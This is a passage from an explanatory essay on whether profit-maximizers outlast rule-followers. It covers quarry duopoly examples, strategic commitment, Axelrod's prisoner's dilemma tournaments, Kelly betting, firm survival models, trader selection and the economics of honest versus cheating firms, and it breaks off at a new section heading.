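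Now suppose the first quarry has signed contracts that commit it to producing 6, and its rival knows this. The rival does best by producing 3. The committed quarry earns 18, and the rival earns 9.

The contracts matter because 6 is not the best reply to 3. Once the rival has cut back to 3, the first quarry could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5. A rival that expected this would not have cut back to 3. The first quarry therefore gets the extra profit only if it can't recalculate its output after the rival cuts back.

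An agent in a conflict can gain power by giving up options, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling made famous in 1960. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it convinces the enemy that it won't retreat.

### Hiring someone with other goals

A quarry can also commit itself through the person who runs it. John Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner who wants to maximize profit can earn more by handing control to a manager who cares about something besides profit. Suppose the manager likes a big operation and acts as if every ton were worth an extra $3. Her best output is then 7.5 − q₂/2. Against a rival that maximizes profit, she produces 6, the rival produces 3, and the owner gets the 18 without signing contracts with customers.

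The rival's owner can do the same. If each owner picks the manager who earns the most profit given the other's choice, both pick one who treats each ton as worth $2.40 more than it is. Each quarry then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52. The table shows the first quarry's profit for each combination.

| First quarry's manager | Rival's manager maximizes profit | Rival's manager adds $2.40 a ton |
|---|---|---|
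| Maximizes profit | 16 | 10.24 |
| Adds $2.40 a ton | 17.92 | 11.52 |

Whatever the rival does, an owner earns more by hiring a manager who values output for its own sake. Both owners therefore hire one, and both earn less than if neither had, while the town pays less for gravel.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that the best kind of manager depends on how firms compete. When firms choose quantities, owners want managers who push output beyond the profit-maximizing level. When firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices, owners want managers who gain less from an extra sale than the firm does. Such a manager keeps prices high, which encourages the rival to do the same. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegating decisions to managers moves quantity competition towards perfect competition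 and price competition towards collusion. An agent can therefore gain from being known as aggressive or gentle, depending on the market.

The incentive to hire such managers isn't always strong. Fershtman and Judd found that owners depart less from profit maximization when they are unsure what costs will be. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let owners and managers bargain over the contract and found that both firms may then go back to maximizing profit. The argument also holds only if the rival sees the contract and believes the owner won't secretly change it.

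### Losing less than a rival

Commitment works by making the rival retreat. A firm can also get ahead of a rival that doesn't react, by accepting a loss to impose a larger one on the rival.

Suppose the rival always produces 4. The first quarry would maximize its profit by also producing 4, and each would earn 16. If it produces 6 instead, the price falls to $4, and it earns 12 while the rival earns 8. It gives up 4 in profit to reduce its rival's profit by 8. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called such behavior spiteful and used it to argue against Milton Friedman's conjecture that firms survive by maximizing profit. The spiteful firm is less likely to survive than it would be if it maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

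A little algebra shows how far this can go. The first quarry's lead over its rival is

(12 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂) = F(q₁) − F(q₂), where F(q) = 12q − q².

F is highest at q = 6, so a quarry that cares only about its lead should produce 6 whatever its rival does. Its lead will then be (6 − q₂)², which is never negative, so the rival can't earn more than it does. But if both quarries are spiteful, both produce 6, the price falls to the $2 cost, and neither earns a profit.

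Schaffer's result requires market power, meaning that a firm's own output affects the price. In a market with *n* quarries, profit-maximizers produce 12/(n + 1) each, while quarries that maximize only their lead over rivals produce 12/n each. With two quarries, these outputs are 4 and 6. With 100, they are about 0.119 and 0.120, so spite and ordinary profit-seeking lead to almost the same output.

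The outcome also depends on which firms compete with each other for survival. Imagine a second town where two profit-maximizing quarries earn 16 each. The spiteful quarry, which earns 12, ranks below both of them if investors compare all four quarries, but it survives if the richer quarry in each town survives. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, similarly found in a model of evolution that spite could not evolve when selection compared each type with the whole population, but evolved readily when selection depended on local outcomes.

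### Copying whoever did best

Firms can drift to the spiteful output without meaning any harm. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that firms end up at the output of perfect competition, where price equals cost, if each copies whichever output earned the most in the previous round, apart from occasional mistakes. Suppose both quarries produce 4 until one produces 6 by mistake. It earns 12 and its rival earns 8, so the rival copies it. Both then produce 6 and earn nothing. If one of them later tries a different output, the one still at 6 earns more, so the change doesn't spread.

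Imitators do much better against a maximizer. If an imitator produces 6, the maximizer's best reply is to produce 3. The imitator then earns 18 and the maximizer earns 9, so the imitator keeps producing 6. It gets the benefits of commitment without understanding why commitment works. Burkhard Schipper proved in 2009 that when some firms imitate and others always choose the best reply to the last round's outputs, the imitators earn more on average in the long run.

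Schipper also conjectured that if firms could switch rules, the imitators would eventually take over. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, show that this needn't happen. In their model, firms sometimes adopt whichever rule has the best average record, and all of them end up using the same rule, which can be either imitation or best reply. Suppose two imitators have each produced 6 and earned nothing for many rounds. If one of them tries the best-reply rule by mistake, it produces 3 and earns 9. The other earns 18 that round, but its average still includes all the rounds of zero profit, so best reply can have the better average and spread just as imitation becomes profitable.

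In an experiment, people played a Cournot duopoly against computers and, on average, easily beat every learning program except one that copied the more successful player. This led Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, to study how badly an imitator can be exploited by the toughest opponent they could define. That opponent knows exactly what the imitator will do, never makes a mistake, and cares only about its total lead over an infinite number of rounds. In a symmetric two-player game with a finite number of actions, even this opponent can't extend its lead forever unless the game contains a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where some other action beats whatever the imitator has just copied.

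The quarries' game has no such cycle because each lead is the difference between two values of F. If the opponent moves from 4 to 5, the imitator copies it, and the opponent then moves to 6, the opponent's two leads are F(5) − F(4) = 3 and F(6) − F(5) = 1. The F(5) terms cancel, so the total is F(6) − F(4) = 4, exactly what the opponent would have gained by going straight to 6. No sequence of moves can gain more than a single direct move can. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), by the same three economists, proves that in all games with this structure, called exact potential games, an imitator can fall behind by at most the largest gap possible in a single round.

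"Unbeatable" here means only that the imitator doesn't fall far behind, so two imitators who produce 6 are unbeatable even though they earn nothing. But imitation can also discourage an opponent that wants a high payoff from trying to get ahead. Duersch and colleagues use the example of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Someone who goes straight against a swerving imitator gets 4 once, but then the imitator goes straight too, so a patient opponent does better by swerving every time.

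### The prisoner's dilemma tournaments

If both quarries held output to 3, each would earn 18 instead of 16. But either could then raise its output to 4 and earn 20, leaving the other with 15. When each quarry chooses between 3 and 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by producing 4 whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both produce 3 than if both produce 4. (From the town's point of view, this cooperation is a cartel.) If the game is repeated, an agent can make its cooperation depend on how the other has behaved.

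In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the two players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. Tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both tournaments.

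Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its opponent, so it can't outscore the opponent it is playing. It wins tournaments by getting many high-scoring draws. For example, suppose four players, two using tit-for-tat and two always defecting, each play the other three for ten rounds. Each tit-for-tat player scores 30 against the other and loses 9 to 14 against each defector, for a total of 48. Each defector wins two matches 14 to 9 and draws the third at 10, for a total of 38. By contrast, the quarry that always produces 6 never falls behind but can end up with nothing. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) describes the same pattern in later tournaments, where cooperative strategies typically have the highest totals while losing most of their matches.

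Axelrod drew four lessons from tit-for-tat's success: don't envy the opponent's score, don't defect first, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. Later work has weakened the case for tit-for-tat as an all-purpose strategy. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalyzed data from Axelrod's first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, how the winner was chosen, and the exact payoffs.

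Mistakes are a particular problem for tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates back, and they keep alternating defections. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat avoids much of this loss by sometimes letting a defection go unpunished.

*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a 2004 anniversary tournament in which a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 233 entries. The team's programs could recognize each other, and they colluded to raise one member's score. They took the top three places. Many people thought this violated the spirit of the game, in which the players can't communicate. The programs that sacrificed points did what their designers wanted, so a strategy's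 own score can be a poor guide to whether it helps its group win.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a player can force an unequal split. Their "zero-determinant" strategies fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does. An extortionate player can, for instance, ensure that

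my score − 1 = 3 × (your score − 1).

Since two players who always defect get 1 point a round, this means the extortioner's gain from cooperation is three times the opponent's. With Axelrod's payoffs, one strategy that does this cooperates with the following probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 |
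| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

An opponent who always cooperates gets about 1.91 points a round, while the extortioner gets 3.73. The opponent can punish the extortioner by defecting, but this also lowers its own score. An opponent that only adjusts its play to raise its own score will therefore learn to give in. Press and Dyson note that an opponent who understands the extortioner's strategy can refuse an unfair split. The game then becomes an ultimatum, and the outcome depends on which player holds out longer.

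This is a serious objection to the idea that maximizers do best against rivals. An opponent that maximizes against a fixed extortioner gets about half as much as the extortioner. But an extortioner does badly against another extortioner. Each demands three times the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so both score 1.

Extortion can work on people. In laboratory experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computers. When the game was long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program did better than a generous one. More than half of the extortioners eventually averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. It matters that people knew they were playing a computer, because they may be less willing to accept an unfair split from another person.

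*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), the largest study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas so far, tested 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments with different opponents, match lengths and error rates. No strategy did well in every setting, and tit-for-tat was no longer among the leaders. In an earlier version of the study, tit-for-tat's median finish in standard tournaments was about a third of the way down the table.

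Ten of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments came from algorithms that tried many variations and kept those that scored well. These strategies had an advantage because they had trained against some of the opponents they faced in the tournaments. They are also hard to classify as maximizers or rule-followers, because a training program optimized them but they follow fixed rules during a match.

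Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice. They still recommend returning both cooperation and defection, and not defecting first when matches are long and free of errors. But they find that it helps to be clever and a little envious, and to cooperate about as much as the other players do on average. Two of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments were given the match length and defected in the last two rounds. Earlier research on the trained strategies found that they cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Zero-determinant strategies did poorly because they tried to exploit everyone and couldn't return to mutual cooperation when an opponent resisted.

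A player may be able to cooperate and still protect itself. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a strategy called CAPRI, which bases each move on the last three rounds. It belongs to a small group of "friendly rivals", which cooperate with their own kind and never let an opponent earn more than they do in the long run. In simulated evolution, CAPRI overwhelmed other strategies under a wide range of conditions. These results apply to games that go on indefinitely, where future rounds count as much as the present one. A firm that might close next year has less reason to wait for the benefits of cooperation.

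### Which preferences would evolution favor?

A strategy in a tournament is a fixed program, but economists have also asked which preferences would survive if agents pursued them intelligently. An agent might care about fairness, status or its rival's profit, and choose the action that best serves those concerns. Its survival, whether through evolution or in a market, would still depend only on its actual payoff.

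Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game with a continuous range of actions, some amount of almost any kind of bias is profitable if others can see it. The proof compares two effects, which are easy to calculate for the quarries. Suppose one quarry slightly overvalues output and produces 4.2 instead of 4.

- If its rival stays at 4, its profit falls from 16 to 15.96. This is the direct effect, and it is tiny because profit barely changes near its maximum.
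- If its rival sees the bias and cuts its output to 3.9, the profit rises to 16.38. This is the indirect effect, and it is about ten times as large.

The bias that helps can be either spite or kindness. When firms choose quantities, a little spite raises profit, because a quarry owner who wants to hurt a rival produces more and the rival responds by producing less. A little kindness lowers profit in that setting, but it can raise profit when firms choose prices. The theorem therefore explains why pure profit-seekers can fail to take over, but it doesn't imply that kinder agents will replace them.

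It also doesn't predict that profit-maximizers will disappear. Imagine a large population in which some quarries always produce 6 and the rest maximize profit. Random pairs meet, and maximizers can tell which type they face. A committed quarry earns 18 from a maximizer but nothing from another committed quarry, while a maximizer earns 9 from a committed quarry and 16 from another maximizer. If *p* is the share of committed quarries, the two types do equally well when

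18(1 − p) = 9p + 16(1 − p),

which gives p = 2/11. If fewer than 18% of the quarries are committed, commitment pays better and spreads. If more are, maximizing pays better. At the balance point, both types earn about 14.7, less than the 16 that everyone would earn in a population of maximizers.

### Hidden dispositions and random matching

The quarries adjusted to each other because each could see what kind of rival it faced. If the rival can't tell that a quarry is committed to 6, it has no reason to produce less than 4. The committed quarry then earns only 12, while maximizers facing each other earn 16. In 2007, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved more generally that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences and agents meet at random in a large population, any outcome that survives evolution must be a Nash equilibrium of the real payoffs. In the quarries' market, that means everyone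 produces 4, just as profit-maximizers would.

In practice, rivals can usually see an agent's disposition only in part. Heifetz and colleagues gave an example in which agents see each other's preferences imperfectly, and the population still didn't settle on maximizing real payoffs. But an agent has a reason to fake a useful disposition. A profit-maximizer that could pass for a committed quarry would get its rival to cut output to 3, then produce 4.5 itself and earn 20.25. If many did this, rivals would stop believing the signs of commitment. The economist Larry Samuelson objected in 2001 that theories of this kind should explain why agents can observe each other's preferences instead of assuming that they can.

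A disposition that rivals can't see can still benefit an agent if agents tend to meet their own kind. Suppose nearly all quarries produce 4, but a few hold back to 3, and nobody can tell which is which. With random matching, a restrained quarry almost always meets an ordinary one, so it earns 15 while ordinary quarries earn 16. If family ties or geography pair it with another restrained quarry half the time, it averages (18 + 15)/2 = 16.5. In this example, restrained quarries earn more than ordinary ones once they meet each other more than a third of the time.

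In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out what preferences evolution would favor in such a population. Their surviving agent, *Homo moralis*, maximizes

(1 − κ) × (its own payoff) + κ × (the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way).

The second part resembles Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only as one could want everyone to act. The weight κ (kappa) equals the degree to which agents tend to meet their own type. Each quarry then produces 12/(3 + κ). With random matching, κ is 0 and each produces 4, as a profit-maximizer would. If agents always meet their own type, κ is 1 and each produces 3. This agent is moral only towards the other player, though, so two Kantian quarries would charge the town the same price as a cartel.

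The next table compares what a rare quarry with a fixed output would earn in a population of profit-maximizers.

| Fixed output | Hidden, random matching | Visible, random matching | Hidden, meets its own kind half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 13.5 | **16.5** |
| 4 (same as maximizers) | **16** | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | **18** | 6 |

The restrained quarry does worse when others can see its restraint, because a maximizer responds by producing 4.5. A visible norm against taking advantage of others can therefore hurt an agent if rivals learn from it only that the agent won't fight back. Tit-for-tat avoids this problem by making its restraint conditional. A reputation for honest dealing can also help an agent if it leads others to offer better terms, but that depends on customers and partners, whom the quarry model doesn't include.

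The case for maximizers is strongest in a large market of strangers, where no one can tell what a rival intends and no firm can move the price. With only two firms, even hidden dispositions can matter if survival depends on beating the other firm. The quarry that produces 6 against an unsuspecting rival earns 12 instead of 16, but the rival earns only 8.

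## Does market competition remove those who do not maximize?

A quarry needs enough market power to move the price if it is to hurt its rival more than it hurts itself. The usual argument for maximizers, called the market selection hypothesis, concerns markets where no firm has that power. Many economists have argued that firms in such markets that fail to maximize profit lose money or grow too slowly, and eventually disappear.

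The American economist Armen Alchian gave an early, cautious version of the argument in 1950. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. A firm survives if it covers its costs, whether through calculation, habit or luck. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), a survey of this research, Blume and Easley quote his comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If every hardware shop in town sets its prices 50% above cost, competition can't select a better pricing method, because no shop uses one.

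Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business that behaves like a maximizer, for whatever reason, will prosper and have money to expand, while one that doesn't will shrink unless outsiders keep funding it. He concluded that economists could therefore treat profit maximization as a summary of what it takes to survive.

### How profit turns into growth

Suppose two shops each start with $100,000 and reinvest all their profit. One earns 10% a year on its capital and the other earns 8%.

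| Years | Share of the two shops' capital held by the 10% shop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 50 | 71% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 250 | 99% |

The less profitable shop doesn't go bankrupt here, but its share of the market keeps shrinking. In practice it may also start losing money, because prices fall as the more profitable one expands. But the result depends on saving as well as profit. If the owner of the 10% shop spends half her profit on herself, her business grows by only 5% a year, and the 8% shop grows faster.

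Sidney Winter worked out this mechanism in the 1960s and 1970s, and again with Richard Nelson in a 1982 book. In their model, prices never change and all firms can use the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always the most profitable, and the firms run that way take over. Nelson and Winter warned that in a real market, the most profitable way may depend on what other firms are doing.

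The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, economists should model the selection itself and not just assume its result.

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) built such a model, in which firms can finance growth only from their own earnings. Under reasonable conditions, maximizers drive out equally patient owners whose firms keep earning lower returns, so the first half of Friedman's argument holds.

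Even if only profit-maximizers survive, the market may not behave as the standard theory of competition predicts. Suppose some bakeries rely on labor and others on machines. As the labor-intensive bakeries expand, wages rise, and the machine bakeries become more profitable. They expand in turn and push up the price of machines. If prices react strongly enough, the swings can go on forever. Every surviving bakery maximizes profit, but much of the capital is misallocated at any given time. Blume and Easley construct an economy of profit-maximizers that produces less than it could with the same resources.

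*Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) comes closer to Friedman's conclusion, using a model in which firms don't try to maximize anything. One new firm enters the market each period, whether or not it can expect a profit. Each firm picks its output at random, never changes it, and leaves if its accumulated wealth falls below zero. In the long run, the only survivors are firms that have the best technology, face the best demand and happen to produce the profit-maximizing output.

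Luo's result requires an endless stream of new firms, low entry costs, and firms that are very small compared with the market. Random entry also deals with Alchian's worry, since some firm eventually tries almost every possible output. But in Luo's model, a firm's profits change after entry only when other firms enter or leave, so outside shocks such as a bad winter never affect them.

### Maximize what?

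The bold shop that staked everything each year maximized its expected capital but was almost certain to go bankrupt. A betting game shows how the size of the stake affects growth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bettor who starts with $25 can stake any share of her money on heads at even odds. Each dollar she stakes earns 20 cents on average, so she maximizes her expected wealth by staking everything on every flip. If she does, her chance of having any money left after ten flips is 0.6%.

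If she stakes a fixed share *f* each time, her money grows in the long run at a rate per flip of

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

| Share staked | Growth per flip | Average wealth after 300 flips | Median wealth after 300 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $9,506 | $2,279 |
| 20% | **2.0%** | $3.2 million | **$10,504** |
| 40% | −0.2% | $266 billion | $12 |
| 100% | Ruin | **$14 trillion trillion** | $0 |

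The enormous average in the last row comes entirely from the chance of 300 heads in a row, which is less than one in 10⁶⁶.

The best stake for growth is 20%. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the general formula in the 1950s. At even odds, a bettor who wins with probability *p* should stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of her money. If several people bet on this coin and never take money out, the one who follows Kelly's formula is practically certain to end up with almost all of their combined wealth.

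She is also a maximizer, because the rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. But following it takes almost no calculation, so she is a rule-follower as well. Her objective separates her from the bettor who stakes everything.

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, had 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, play this game with real money. Each started with $25, had half an hour to play, and could win up to $250. Although they knew the odds, 28% lost practically everything, and 18 people staked all their money on a single flip. Only 21% reached the maximum. In simulations, 95% of players who always staked the same share of their money, anywhere from 10% to 20%, reached it.

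The average stake was a sensible 15%, but people bet too little and then too much. Most of them would have done better following a steady rule than their own judgment. Two-thirds bet on tails at least once, so few were maximizing expected wealth, and their losses are weak evidence of how deliberate maximizers would do.

### Why a profit-maximizing firm is certain to fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that even a firm with the ordinary objective of maximizing profit is certain to fail eventually. In their model, the firm's earnings vary randomly but are positive on average. The owner decides how much to pay out as dividends and how much to keep in reserve, and the firm fails if the reserve runs out. Maximizing profit means maximizing the expected value of all future dividends, with later dividends counting for less.

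Suppose a café gains $1,000 in 60% of months and loses $1,000 in the other 40%, and its owner values a dividend 1% less for each month she has to wait. Each extra $1,000 in the reserve reduces the chance of failure by less than the previous $1,000 did, and keeping it there delays her dividend. Her best policy is to let the reserve grow to $9,000 and pay out everything above that.

The café is therefore never more than nine bad months in a row from closing, however well it does. Such a run is rare, but a longer period in which losses outnumber gains can also use up the reserve, so with unlimited time the café will eventually close. Starting from a full reserve, it lasts about 43 years on average.

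A more cautious owner might pay out a fixed amount that is less than the café earns on average, and let the reserve grow without limit. For a firm whose earnings vary continuously, Dutta and Radner give the chance that it never fails as

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s],

where *m* is average earnings, *w* is the fixed payout, *y* is the starting reserve and *s* is the variance of earnings. The café earns $200 a month on average. If the owner pays out $100 a month and starts with $9,000, the formula gives roughly an 85% chance of staying open forever.

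The maximizer's choice is sensible because her expected dividends are worth about $19,500 today, while the fixed payments are worth at most $9,900. She also keeps her dividends when the café closes and can use them to open another one. The theorem shows that her café will eventually close, but she may not mind.

Suppose ten cafés like hers open every year, along with one that will never fail. Since the maximizers' cafés last 43 years on average, about 430 of them will be open at any time. The number of permanent cafés keeps rising, and after 430 years they are the majority. Dutta and Radner prove that the share of profit-maximizers falls towards zero in markets of this kind, but this can take a very long time. If the maximizers had reason to keep up to $20,000 in reserve, their cafés would last more than 4,000 years on average.

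Dutta and Radner argue that owners of the best firms can attract investors without maximizing profit, because these firms can earn more than investors would get elsewhere. If investors can get 10% elsewhere and a café could earn them 15%, its owner can offer them 10% and use the rest to build up an oversized reserve. Competition for capital prevents this only if others can copy the best firm instantly and without limit.

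The model leaves out takeovers. A firm with a huge reserve is an attractive target, and Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a takeover could limit hoarding, though they doubt it would end the practice. They also cite a 1992 model in which most surviving firms put survival first, but the few remaining maximizers hold most of the money.

### People who put survival first

This argument matters only if some owners care more about staying in business than about profit. *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which people had a cash account that moved up and down at random, with slightly more rises than falls. Players set a maximum for the account, and the computer paid them anything above it. If the account hit zero, they were bankrupt for the rest of the round. The round ended at a random moment, and players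 lost any cash still in the account.

In one version of the game, the most profitable maximum balance also gave a high chance of survival, and players moved decisively towards it. In the other, maximizing profit meant a high risk of bankruptcy, and players persistently kept too much cash in the account and earned less as a result. The bias towards survival remained when Oprea changed the feedback, the numbers and the wording.

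Ordinary caution can't explain why players set the maximum balance in their accounts above the profit-maximizing level, even though the instructions stressed that only withdrawals counted. Money already withdrawn was safe, while money in the account could be lost at any moment. Oprea calculates in the online supplement that someone who dislikes risk should set a maximum below the profit-maximizing level, and that an extremely cautious player should withdraw everything at once and go bankrupt.

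The players weren't competing with each other, so the experiment doesn't show that their bias would be profitable in a market. But it suggests that many real owners may be like the cautious café owner.

### Traders with wrong beliefs

Selection among traders can be more direct than selection among firms, because traders who bet badly lose money to those who bet well. Suppose traders can buy two kinds of ticket, one that pays out if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays out if it lands tails. A realist knows the chance of heads is 0.5, but an optimist thinks it is 0.6. Each divides her savings between the two kinds of ticket according to her beliefs.

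When the coin lands heads, the optimist's wealth rises by 20% compared with the realist's, because 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it lands tails, it falls by 20%, because 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One of each leaves her with 1.2 × 0.8 = 96% of the relative wealth she had before. Her average loss per flip, in logarithms, is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

This quantity is the relative entropy of the true odds with respect to her beliefs. It measures how wrong she is, and it is zero only if her beliefs are exactly right. If the two traders are equally patient, her wealth relative to the realist's falls by half about every 34 flips.

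Patience matters because a trader who spends less today has more to bet with tomorrow. Economists measure it by the discount factor β, the value a person puts on a dollar's worth of satisfaction one period from now. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two into a survival index:

survival index = ln β − relative entropy.

They prove that a trader whose index is lower than another trader's ends up with nothing. So an optimist with a discount factor of 0.99 outlasts a realist with a discount factor of 0.96.

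| Trader | Belief in heads | β | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient optimist | 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | **−0.0305** |
| Impatient realist | 0.5 | 0.96 | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |

In the long run, the market price also reflects the optimist's mistake. A heads ticket costs one and a half times as much as a tails ticket, although the coin is fair.

In complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome, traders with more accurate beliefs outlast the others if everyone is equally patient. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed this. A trader's attitude toward risk does not affect whether she survives.

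That seems to contradict the betting game, where the size of the stake determined who grew richer. Someone who wrongly thought that the 60% coin landed heads 55% of the time would stake 10% under the Kelly rule and grow richer, while someone who knew the true odds but staked 40% would grow poorer. The results differ because traders in these models also choose how much to save, whereas the bettors never took money out. Sandroni cites an earlier result by Blume and Easley that resembles the betting game. When all traders save in the same way and none maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, the most accurate trader needn't become the richest.

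The theorems have other limits. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that the hypothesis holds if either the economy's resources or traders' relative risk aversion has a ceiling, but that it can't be extended much further. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems, which covers traders who learn and differ in patience. The traders in the coin example never change their beliefs, so the example doesn't depend on that theorem.

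More importantly, every trader in these models maximizes her expected utility. Selection among them depends on how accurate and patient they are, so the results can't show that maximizers beat rule-followers. Blume and Easley's survey describes a 2005 result that compares fixed investment rules directly. The investors all reinvest the same share of their winnings and follow simple rules that don't depend on prices. An investor who divides her money among assets in proportion to their expected payoffs drives out the others, as long as the others' combined holdings don't amount to the same portfolio. Her rule is easy to follow, but she has to know the expected payoffs.

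### When some bets are missing

Real markets are incomplete. A hardware shop owner can't buy insurance against a discount store opening down the road. In an incomplete market, a trader with accurate beliefs can lose out without making any mistake.

Suppose optimists overestimate what an asset will pay and bid up its price. A realist sees that the asset is now a poor investment. She could profit from the optimists' error by betting directly against their beliefs, but if no such bet is available, her best choice may be to save less and spend more now. The optimists keep saving because they expect high returns, and they eventually own nearly everything, even though the realist has maximized her utility correctly at every step.

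Blume and Easley present such cases as examples, which show that selection can fail but not how often. They also note Sandroni's finding that traders with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, which leads to the Kelly rule, still have an advantage in incomplete markets.

Investors with wrong beliefs can also keep badly run firms in business. If every investor judged firms correctly, none would fund a firm that didn't maximize profit, and competition would have no such firms to remove. When investors disagree, some will fund these firms, which can last as long as their backers have money. In the incomplete markets that Blume and Easley studied in 2002, the backers' wealth sometimes grew.

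### How long do badly run firms last?

These theorems describe the long run, but a firm that earns 8% while its rival earns 10% takes about 38 years to fall to half its rival's size. Evidence from real industries also suggests that selection is slow.

Chad Syverson reported in 2004 that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. If competition quickly removed inefficient producers, the gap should be much smaller. But a comparison at one point in time can't show how long each plant survives, and some of the weak plants may have been new and about to close.

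An experiment in India, reported by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2013, gives more direct evidence. They gave free management advice to randomly chosen plants at large textile firms. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with plants that didn't get the full advice. The firms had passed up these large gains mostly because they didn't know about the methods or didn't believe they would help, yet they had stayed in business. The researchers concluded that a shortage of managers' time had kept better-run firms from expanding and driving the others out.

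Selection seems to be stronger where customers can easily switch suppliers. Syverson also studied ready-mixed concrete, which is too heavy and sets too quickly to travel far, so each area has its own market. Where many plants were close together, average productivity was higher and there were fewer very unproductive plants. But low productivity is only a rough sign that a firm isn't maximizing profit, since a well-run plant can have old equipment.

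## Does competition push out those who keep moral and legal rules?

Unlike the Indian textile firms, a firm that keeps moral and legal rules knows it is giving up profit. How much it loses to a rival that cheats depends on what happens to the rival afterward.

Suppose the owner of the hardware shop could sell a batch of uncertified smoke alarms as certified ones and make an extra $10,000. If customers find out, she will lose $3,000 of profit a year, starting next year. A dollar of next year's profit is worth 80 cents to her today, a dollar the year after is worth 64 cents, and so on, partly because the shop may not last. The lost profit is therefore worth $12,000 to her today.

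Write *g* for the gain from cheating, *p* for the chance that someone catches her, *v* for the yearly profit she would then lose, δ for the value today of a dollar next year, and F for any fine. Cheating pays when

g > p × vδ/(1 − δ) + pF.

With no fine and a 50% chance of detection, her expected loss is $6,000, so cheating is profitable. If the chance of detection rises to 90%, her expected loss is $10,800 and cheating is no longer profitable. The other rows of the table change one or two of the numbers.

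| Situation | *v* | δ | *p* | Fine | Expected loss | Net gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection uncertain | $3,000 | 0.8 | 50% | none | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Detection likely | $3,000 | 0.8 | 90% | none | $10,800 | −$800 |
| Detection likely, thin profits | $1,000 | 0.8 | 90% | none | $3,600 | $6,400 |
| Detection likely, shop may soon close | $3,000 | 0.5 | 90% | none | $2,700 | $7,300 |
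| Detection uncertain, with a fine | $3,000 | 0.8 | 50% | $10,000 | $11,000 | −$1,000 |

In every row, a norm-bound owner refuses to cheat. If the last column is positive, it shows her compliance cost. If it is negative, a maximizer would be honest too, so the norm costs her nothing.

Markets therefore favor honest firms when customers come back often, discover cheating quickly and can buy elsewhere, and when firms expect to stay in business for years. Competition lowers profits, so a cheating firm has less to lose, but it also lets customers leave. A monopolist that sells bad smoke alarms may keep nearly all of its customers. Honest firms should do best where customers can switch sellers but profits are still high enough that losing customers deters cheating.

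### How misconduct spreads without anyone getting greedier

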